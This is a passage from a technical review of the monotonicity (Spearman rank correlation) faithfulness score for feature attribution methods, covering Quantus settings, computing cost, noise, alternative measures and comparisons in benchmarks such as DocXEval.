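The "uniform" setting draws replacement values at random, as the definition requires. The tutorial uses "black" for several other tests, and Quantus makes it the default for the faithfulness correlation. A user who copied that setting into MonotonicityCorrelation would get the same altered image ten times. The Quantus documentation also lists two replacement options based on a patch of the image. These take some account of nearby pixels but don't sample from a conditional distribution. Hedström and colleagues note that users can supply their own replacement function, which would allow conditional sampling.

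Grouping makes the bigger difference. Each group covers a sixteenth of the image, so the test doesn't measure how pixels rank within a group. Changing many pixels together can reveal effects that changing one at a time misses, but it makes the altered image less realistic.

Groups also make the treatment of signs more important. If a group contains attributions of 8 and −5, their magnitudes add to 13, but the signed values add to 3. The sum of magnitudes is closer to the definition, which uses magnitudes. The tutorial's call doesn't specify which sum to use, so users should check the setting before interpreting a score.

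Normalisation is harmless if it divides all attributions for an input by the same positive number, because this preserves their order. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 replaced a default that treated positive and negative values differently, which can change the ranking. For example, dividing 8 and −5 each by the largest magnitude with the same sign would turn them into 1 and −1, which tie in magnitude. Version 0.1.6 fixed a bug in the "uniform" option. Papers that report Quantus scores should therefore give the version as well as the settings.

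The Quantus toolkit prints a warning that the score is likely to be sensitive to the replacement, the number of draws and a threshold called "eps", which is not part of the score's definition. Hedström and colleagues show that the choice of replacement pixels can affect how a faithfulness test ranks explanation methods. Quantus' *Getting Started* advises users to vary the settings to which a test is sensitive.

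### Computing cost

The tutorial's shortcuts are understandable because the full procedure takes so many model runs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one. With 100 draws per pixel, scoring one image takes about 5 million runs, or about 84 minutes at 1,000 runs per second. The tutorial's 16 groups and ten draws take only 160 runs, plus one for the original prediction. Since version 0.6.0, Quantus has processed inputs for this score in batches, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of altered images.

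Fewer draws make the estimated losses less accurate. Suppose the output changes linearly with each feature and the draws are normal and centred on the actual value. If one feature's true expected loss is 50% larger than another's, estimates from ten draws rank the two in the wrong order about 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for 100 draws.

Scoring a random sample of pixels would keep the test closer to the definition than grouping does. With 500 pixels and 100 draws each, it takes about 50,000 runs. Grouping pixels by one method's attributions would also mean recomputing the losses for each method.

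Conditional draws need the same number of runs, but they also require estimating the distributions. Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a 2018 laptop to estimate the matrices for conditional Shapley values in their gene experiment. The monotonicity score should need much less computation for this step, because it uses only one distribution per feature, given all the others, while Shapley values require conditional expectations for many subsets of features. If the features are jointly normal, inverting their covariance matrix once gives all of the distributions the score needs.

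## What a rank correlation keeps and discards

Although Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez assume that attributions should be proportional to expected losses, their score compares only how the two rank the features. Attributions of 100, 2 and 1 get the same score as 3, 2 and 1 against any set of losses. If the losses are 3, 2 and 1, both sets of attributions score 1, although the first gives 97% of its total to a feature with half of the total loss.

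### Size and sign

Adding the same amount to every positive attribution doesn't change the score either, since 103, 102 and 101 are in the same order as 3, 2 and 1. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in four image tests that add or remove pixels in order of attribution. They consider it a flaw because the added constant makes unimportant pixels look almost as important as the others. Non-sensitivity detects part of this problem, because the constant gives nonzero attributions to features that the model ignores.

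The score discards the signs of the attributions because it uses their absolute values, and the losses have no signs to compare them with. An explanation given to a loan applicant could show high debts lowering the predicted risk and a high income raising it, and still score 1.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested size and sign separately on 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They increased each feature in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. SHAP magnitudes had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the size of the change, but signed SHAP values had one of −0.05 with the signed change. For the weights of a simple sentiment classifier, the two correlations were 0.10 and 0.41. The better method therefore depends on whether signs count.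 All four correlations may be low partly because the attributions explained the classifier, while the changes were measured in the language model.

Keeping the signs of attributions also changed one method's result in another test, which checks whether attributions change when random numbers replace some of a network's weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that integrated gradients fails this test with absolute values but passes it with signed ones.

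### Every place in the ranking counts equally

Suppose six features have expected losses of 100, 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that swaps only the top two features has a rank correlation of 0.94, and so does one that swaps only the bottom two. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), a study of LIME on text, argues that the first swap should count for more. It also points out that swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation less in a longer list.

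In a list of 25 features, the top five places have little effect on the score:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Top five in reverse order, the rest correct | 0.98 |
| Top five correct, the rest in random order | 0.49 on average |
| Top five correct, the rest in reverse order | −0.02 |

A reader who looks only at the top five features would get the wrong answer from the first explanation and the right one from the third. So Saliency could have ranked the five most important words correctly and still scored 0.00 on the news text.

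### What the score gains by ignoring size

Ranks remove the need for a common unit. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) write in *Confident Feature Ranking* that people often base decisions on the order of the features rather than their values.

The score also stays the same if someone rescales the final losses, for example by taking their square roots. For input times gradient in the small model from the background section, the Pearson correlation is 0.18 with the losses and 0.28 with their square roots, but Spearman's correlation is 0.8 in both cases.

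Using ranks also avoids a problem with requiring attributions to be proportional to expected loss. Suppose a linear model has slopes of 3, 2 and 1, and all three features have the same distribution, centred on their actual values. The expected losses are in the ratio 3:2:1 for absolute error but 9:4:1 for squared error. Proportional attributions would therefore depend on the choice of loss, although the order of the features is the same for both.

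Changing the loss before averaging can change the order of the features. Suppose redrawing feature A always shifts the output by 1, while redrawing feature B shifts it by 3 in a quarter of the draws and not at all in the others. With absolute error, the expected losses are 1 for A and 0.75 for B. With squared error, they are 1 and 2.25. An explanation that ranks A above B is therefore right only under absolute error. Squared error gives more weight to rare, large changes, so the choice of loss should depend on how much such changes matter to the user.

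### Ties and zeros

The test function's two unused inputs raised the scores, and a larger number of unused features can raise them much more. Suppose a model uses only five of 25 features, and an explanation correctly gives the other 20 an attribution of zero. The explanation still scores 0.97 if it ranks the five used features in reverse order. Xie and Al-Moubayed leave unscored features out of their correlations for this reason.

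Zeros can also lower the score. Some methods produce short explanations by giving most features an attribution of zero. If all 25 features have different losses, an explanation that ranks the top five correctly and gives zero to the rest can score at most 0.70. This penalty is fair if the zeros mean that the other 20 features don't matter, but not if they only keep the explanation short.

Equal losses have a similar effect. With four features, a tie between two losses limits the score to 0.95 if all the attributions differ. Rounding errors in the model's output can break ties between features whose losses should be zero, so it makes sense to treat tiny losses as zero before ranking.

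If all the attributions or all the losses are equal, the score is undefined. Shanklin and colleagues note that the faithfulness correlation also needs variance in both of its lists. If software replaces an undefined score with 0, a test that could not be run looks like a failed one.

### How high can a random ranking score?

If the attributions are unrelated to the losses and there are no ties, the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1) for N features. The standard deviation is 0.45 for six features and 0.20 for 25. A random ranking of six features scores 0.83 or more about 3% of the time, and a random ranking of three features gets a perfect score one time in six.

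Curran (2014), in *Monte Carlo error analyses of Spearman's rank test*, gives a formula for how far a correlation ρ lies from zero in standard deviations:

z = arctanh(ρ) √((N − 3)/1.06)

The same approximation gives a 95% interval for each of the published scores on the news text, assuming that the ranking contained 25 words:

| Method | Score | z | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0 | −0.41 to 0.41 |
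| Input times gradient | 0.35 | 1.7 | −0.06 to 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.9 | −0.22 to 0.56 |

All three intervals include zero, and they overlap heavily. An unrelated ranking would score 0.35 or more about 4% of the time, so with three independent methods, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 12%.

These intervals treat the 25 words as a sample from a larger population. Curran distinguishes this sampling uncertainty from errors in the measured values. If the question is only about this excerpt, the 25 words are not a sample, and the main uncertainty comes from the random draws used to estimate the losses. With enough draws, the excerpt can show that none of the three methods ranked its words closely in line with their expected losses, but it cannot show which method suits news texts in general.

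*A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) warns that the standard significance tests still rely on assumptions about the data when they are applied to ranks. A simple alternative is to shuffle the attributions among the features several thousand times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. This takes no extra runs of the model and allows for ties.

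When researchers score only some of the features to save computing time, the correlation also depends on which features they happen to select. Xie and Al-Moubayed's first random selection of 20 features gave SHAP a correlation of −0.08. The average over ten selections was 0.26, close to the 0.24 for all 116 features under the same conditions.

### Noise in the losses

Too few draws can put features with similar losses in the wrong order. Neuhof and Benjamini show the same problem for a related measure, the average magnitude of SHAP values, in a model of bicycle rentals. They repeatedly computed the averages from samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, which placed the month and working-day features differently, appeared in 29.1%.

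Such errors usually move the score towards zero. Curran added random errors of realistic size to 53 pairs of astronomical measurements, and the average Spearman correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.78. *TNOs are Cool* (2012), a survey of objects beyond Neptune, also reports that measurement errors "degrade" the correlation.

The effect can be much larger for the monotonicity score. Suppose 25 features have log-normally distributed expected losses, with 95% of them within a factor of 1.8 of the median, and the output is linear and the draws are normal, as in the previous section's example. Attributions in exactly the right order would score about 0.50 on average with ten draws per feature, and about 0.88 with 100. The Quantus tutorial uses ten draws, so its low average score may partly reflect noise.

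A score near zero can mean that the attributions are poor or that noise in the estimated losses masks the correlation. At any one point, this noise matters less for comparing methods than for judging a single one, because all methods are scored against the same estimated losses, but it still narrows the gaps between their scores.

Averaging over many explained points reduces random variation but not a bias that the points share. In the example above, the average over 1,000 points would still be about 0.50. Taking more draws at each point reduces the bias.

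Another experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed shows how misleading a shared bias can be. They removed internal features of the language model in 100 sentences and ranked the effects using either the sentence's own SHAP values or average SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the simple classifier, the sentence's own values gave the higher correlation in every sentence, with an average of 0.41 compared with −0.27. However, many of the features were inactive in a given sentence, so removing them had no effect, and only the sentence's own values reflected this. Adding more sentences would not have revealed the problem, but leaving out the inactive features changed the average correlations to 0.20 for the sentence's own values and 0.29 for the values averaged over 2,000 sentences.

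### Other measures

The table compares five measures on the six features with losses of 100, 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Attributions | Spearman | Kendall | Weighted Kendall | Pearson | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 4, 3, 2, 1 (proportional) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (order only) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 200, 150, 104, 103, 102, 101 (100 added) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
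| 50, 100, 4, 3, 2, 1 (top two swapped) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 100, 50, 4, 3, 1, 2 (bottom two swapped) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is easier to interpret than Spearman's correlation. The value of 0.87 means that the lists agree on 14 of the 15 pairs. Like Spearman's correlation, tau does not account for size or position. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that tau tends to give smaller values, so a tau of 0.5 does not clearly indicate worse agreement than a Spearman correlation of 0.6.

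Weighted versions penalise mistakes among the top-ranked features more heavily. The version in the table gives each pair a weight of 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the two features' ranks, counted from the largest loss. Another option is to compare only the top k features, as *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) does with a form of Kendall's measure. Both approaches suit explanations that show readers only a few features, but the user has to choose the weights or k, and a different choice may change which method scores best.

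Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the values, but it doesn't test proportionality, because adding a constant to every value in a list leaves it unchanged. It can also depend almost entirely on one or two large losses. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) shows that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when the values in a list are almost equal. Rank correlation has the same problem, because a tiny change can reorder nearly equal values.

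Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their Euclidean norms. For magnitudes and losses, it equals 1 only if the two lists are proportional, so it comes closest to the stated requirement. It again raises the question of whether the attributions should be proportional to absolute or squared error.

Walker and colleagues propose a different test of size for images. It restores pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. At each step, it compares the model's response so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the restored pixels' share of the total attribution, and subtracts the gap from the score. For a photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.992 without this penalty, and guided backpropagation scored 0.975. With the penalty, guided backpropagation scored higher, at 0.908 to 0.809, because its attributions were less scattered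 over unimportant pixels.

In 11 of 12 comparisons, the researchers' measure also ranked methods more consistently across images than the older tests did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods they compared produce visibly different maps, and a measure that simply favoured the least scattered map could also be very consistent.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should always report a ranking of features together with the assumptions behind it, and they offer a ten-item checklist for attributions. A monotonicity score needs a similar list:

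- The loss, the sampling distribution and region, and the number of draws per feature.
- The number of features, how many have zero attributions or zero losses, and the score without the features for which both are zero.
- The range of scores that shuffled attributions produce.
- The Spearman correlation between two sets of losses from separate draws. If this is low, even perfect attributions cannot score well.
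- The number of explained points, the spread of their scores, and the treatment of undefined scores.
- A second measure that fits the explanation's use, such as a top-weighted correlation for a short list of features or cosine similarity if readers will compare sizes.

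## Whether the score agrees with other tests

If the monotonicity score measures faithfulness, it should broadly agree with other tests of faithfulness. When researchers know which of two explanations is better, the better one should also get the higher score. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use, so there is no agreed standard to compare the score with. Two large benchmarks include the Spearman score, but their results differ.

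### A benchmark on documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods using 17 metrics, nine of which measure faithfulness. It tested them on four models that process documents such as letters, forms and receipts. BERT and RoBERTa use only the words and their order, LiLT also uses the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses the words, the layout and the page image. The eight datasets covered classifying a document, labelling each word in it, and answering questions about it.

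A document can have thousands of features, so they grouped them into words and image patches and added up the attributions in each group, scaled by the size of the group. They then replaced each group with a fixed value and computed the relative squared change in the output:

vₖ = (f(x′ₖ) − f(x))² / f(x)²

Here x′ₖ is the document with group k replaced. The score is the Spearman correlation between the magnitudes |aₖ| and the changes vₖ. Dividing by f(x)² doesn't change the ranking. Each group has only one replacement value, so vₖ is a single loss rather than an expected loss.

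To save time, the researchers replaced 1% of the groups at each step, or ten at once in a document with 1,000 groups. All ten then presumably share one measured change, even if only one of them caused it.

They chose the replacement values by trying several on a random 10% to 80% of the groups and keeping those that hurt the model's performance least. They reason that every candidate removes information, so a larger drop in performance probably comes from the inputs being unfamiliar to the model. But a replacement could also do little harm because it leaves some of the information in place.

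Occlusion and feature ablation ranked considerably higher than the other methods on the Spearman score. Both replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. They were also among the top four on average across the faithfulness metrics, along with raw attention and integrated gradients.

The researchers then checked whether the metrics ranked the methods in the same order. Five faithfulness tests agreed strongly with each other. Two of these remove features in order of importance, one restores them in that order, one changes random groups of features, and one, called faithfulness estimation, removes one group at a time. Sensitivity-n correlated with other faithfulness tests at about 0.5 to 0.65. The Spearman score was "only weakly correlated" with faithfulness estimation.

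This weak correlation is surprising because the two tests measure nearly the same changes. Faithfulness estimation is the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the signed drops in output. The Spearman score ignores the signs of those drops, and this difference alone can make the tests disagree. If removing each of three words in turn lowers the output by 5, −4 and 1, attributions of 5, 4 and 1 have a Spearman score of 1 but a faithfulness estimate of only 0.18.

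Document length may also matter. Suppose only five of 100 words have a noticeable effect. An explanation that gets those five exactly right and gives the rest tiny random values has a Pearson correlation close to 1, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.14 on average. Replacing several groups at once could weaken the agreement further, since the listed settings use 1% of the groups for the Spearman score and a single group for faithfulness estimation.

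Saifullah and colleagues use "monotonicity" to mean the true-or-false test from AIX360, which they call unreliable. It returned 0 most of the time, because a little noise in an otherwise rising curve is enough to fail it, and its results for the attribution methods were statistically indistinguishable. In the Quantus tutorial, the same kind of test always returned True, which is no more informative. The Spearman score did separate the methods, so the criticism of the true-or-false test doesn't apply to it.

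### The advantage of methods that resemble the test

Feature ablation replaces a group and uses the change in output as the group's attribution. The Spearman score in *DocXEval* ranks the groups by the square of that change, using the same groups and replacement values. If the test replaced one group at a time and the scaling kept the order, feature ablation would score 1 on any model. Occlusion measures nearly the same thing, but it replaces overlapping windows, each eight tokens long in the text.

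The advantage depends on the attribution method and the test using the same replacement values. In the small model from the background section, feature ablation with zeros gives attributions of 3, 3, 8 and −5. These score 1 if the test also sets features to zero, but only 0.11 if it draws each feature's value from between 0 and 6. The attributions aᵢ = eᵢ would score 1 on any version of the test, since they are the expected losses themselves.

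*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a wide class of tests that perturb the input. If a test measures how well attributions predict the model's output near the explained point, the attributions that minimise the test's error are themselves an explanation method, which scores best by definition. With normally distributed noise and squared error, that method is LIME, and it becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. Similarly, saliency gets a perfect score on the Spearman test when the sampling region is small and equally wide for every feature.

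Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use the resemblance deliberately. They train a neural network to produce attributions that do well on insertion and deletion curves, which add or remove features in order of importance. They argue that this is principled for anyone who accepts those curves as a measure of faithfulness. Because the network is trained to do well on the curves, a high result on them mainly shows that the training worked, and its results on other metrics are more informative.

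A high monotonicity score is weak evidence for choosing feature ablation over another method, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the attributions. Feature ablation's attributions may be accurate about the effect of changing one feature at a time, but they can miss redundant features, as Occlusion-1 did in the model max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃. It would be more useful to report feature ablation's score as a ceiling and compare the methods that don't use the same measurement as the test.

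*DocXEval* gives occlusion some further support, because occlusion also did well on average across faithfulness tests that change many groups at once. Most of those tests used the same replacement values as occlusion, though, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

Readers would draw very different conclusions depending on the attribution method. For LayoutLMv3 on RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, image patches made up 59% of the most important features under occlusion, 83% under raw attention and 18% under integrated gradients. Saifullah and colleagues rank these three methods as the most consistently good across all criteria.

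### A benchmark on images and 3D shapes

In an earlier benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, which represent a shape as a set of points. They used three datasets and three model architectures for each kind of input. On the Spearman score, occlusion came 14th of 17 on images and 13th of 14 on point clouds. One possible reason is that occlusion and the test changed different areas or used different replacement values, which would remove occlusion's advantage.

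On images, the correlation between the methods' ranks on the Spearman score and their ranks on faithfulness estimation is below 0.4. Occlusion, for example, came third on faithfulness estimation but ranked differently on the Spearman score. Klein and colleagues also note that, for one combination of model and dataset, most faithfulness tests ranked DeepLIFT SHAP similarly, but the Spearman score was one of two clear outliers.

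The published ranks for point clouds show how much the agreement depends on which methods are included. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the methods' ranks on the monotonicity score and their ranks on each of the other faithfulness tests, first for all 14 methods and then without the three that use a model's attention weights.

| Other test | What it changes | All 14 methods | Without attention methods |
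|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimation | Features, without a cumulative order | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pixel flipping | Features in order of importance | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Deletion | Features in order of importance | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Iterative removal of features | Features in order of importance | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | Features in order of importance | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Region perturbation | Regions in order of importance | 0.31 | −0.27 |
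| Remove and debias | Features in order of importance | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | −0.53 | −0.07 |
| Sufficiency | – | −0.75 | −0.52 |

Across all 14 methods, the score seems to agree well with several tests that remove or restore features in order. Much of this agreement comes from the three attention methods, which rank near the bottom on all of these tests. Attention methods also work on only one of the three architectures, the transformer, so the comparison is uneven. Among the other 11 methods, only the correlation with faithfulness estimation is clearly different from zero. Two unrelated rankings of 11 methods would have a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6 in 95% of cases.

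The correlation of 0.91 makes sense because faithfulness estimation is the test closest in design to the monotonicity score. But the correlation is much lower on images and weak on documents, so neither test can reliably replace the other.

The agreement between tests on volumes is probably an artefact. The Spearman score, faithfulness estimation and faithfulness correlation produce the same ranking of all 17 methods. In that ranking, six consecutive methods from the paper's list, LIME to Grad-CAM, take places 3 to 8 in their listed order. This would happen if the scores were tied and the software kept the original order. Occlusion's last place on volumes is therefore not good evidence against it.

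### Random and damaged explanations

At a minimum, real explanations should usually score better than random numbers on any faithfulness test. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) measured how often this happens for six metrics. The study used three datasets of reviews and news, two kinds of model, and 8,000 pairs of a real and a random explanation for each combination.

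The "monotonicity" score tested here starts with an empty text, adds words from least to most important, and computes a Pearson correlation between the words' importance and the resulting probabilities. The real explanation scored better in 73% of pairs for BERT and 75% for a convolutional network. The Spearman score was not tested.

The metric closest to the Spearman score removes one word at a time and computes the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the drops in probability. The real explanation scored better on this metric in 67% and 71% of pairs. Comprehensiveness, which removes the top words together, was the best metric on average, with 77% and 76%. It also needed only five runs of the model per explanation, compared with an average of 87.

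Word omission, one of the six kinds of real explanation, raises even the 67% and 71%, because its attributions are exactly the drops that the test measures and its correlation is therefore always 1. If it won every time, the other five kinds beat random numbers in only about 60% of pairs for BERT and 65% for the convolutional network. The Spearman score might do better, because two of those five kinds give only magnitudes, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that uses signs.

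The news text that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used allows a rough comparison with Chan and colleagues' study. With 25 words, scores of 0.00, 0.20 and 0.35 would beat a random ranking about 50%, 84% and 96% of the time, or 76% on average. That average is similar to those of the best metrics in that study, but it comes from a single text.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use a more demanding check, damaging an explanation by a known amount to see which metrics detect it. Infidelity failed when they shuffled the explanation, and two measures of complexity rated the damaged explanation better than the intact one. The outcome for the Spearman score would depend on the kind of damage, because shuffling the attributions brings the average score to zero but reversing their signs doesn't change the score.

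### Models with known importances

Researchers can also build a model in which they know which feature is most important. The GLEAMS recall experiment did something similar, but the difference it reported between recall and monotonicity is probably due to an error in the evaluation.

Rawal and colleagues used models that decide by a protected feature, such as race or gender, but are built to deceive LIME or SHAP. The models behave differently on the artificial inputs these methods create, which makes an irrelevant feature, the foil, look important. The researchers wrote explanations by hand, some with the protected feature ranked first and others with a foil ranked first, and checked whether each metric rated the correct ones higher. The ten models were based on three datasets about credit and crime.

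One of their metrics, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), is closely related to the Spearman score, which they did not include. PGI is the average absolute change in the output when the top features vary randomly near their actual values. For a single top feature, this is the feature's expected loss with absolute error. PGI failed on three of the ten models. On one model based on COMPAS, a dataset from US criminal justice, it was 0.006 for the protected feature and 0.035 for the foil. A monotonicity score that used the same random draws would tend to be higher for explanations that rank the foil above the protected feature.

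This makes unrealistic inputs a more serious problem, because someone can create it on purpose to hide discrimination. Conditional draws might help, but neither this study nor the two benchmarks tested them with the Spearman score.

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric, AXE, which uses only real data. It finds the data points most similar to the explained point in the top features and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict the original output. AXE was right on all ten models. But a feature the model ignores can also score well if it is strongly correlated with one the model uses.

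The score has had little large-scale testing on tabular data, even though single features such as income or age fit its definition better than pixels do. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. They measured faithfulness with faithfulness estimation and a test that removes features in order of importance. Like the Spearman score, faithfulness estimation gives feature ablation a built-in advantage if the metric and the ablation use the same replacement values. The main comparison using the Spearman score on tabular data is still the GLEAMS experiment, which covered three datasets.
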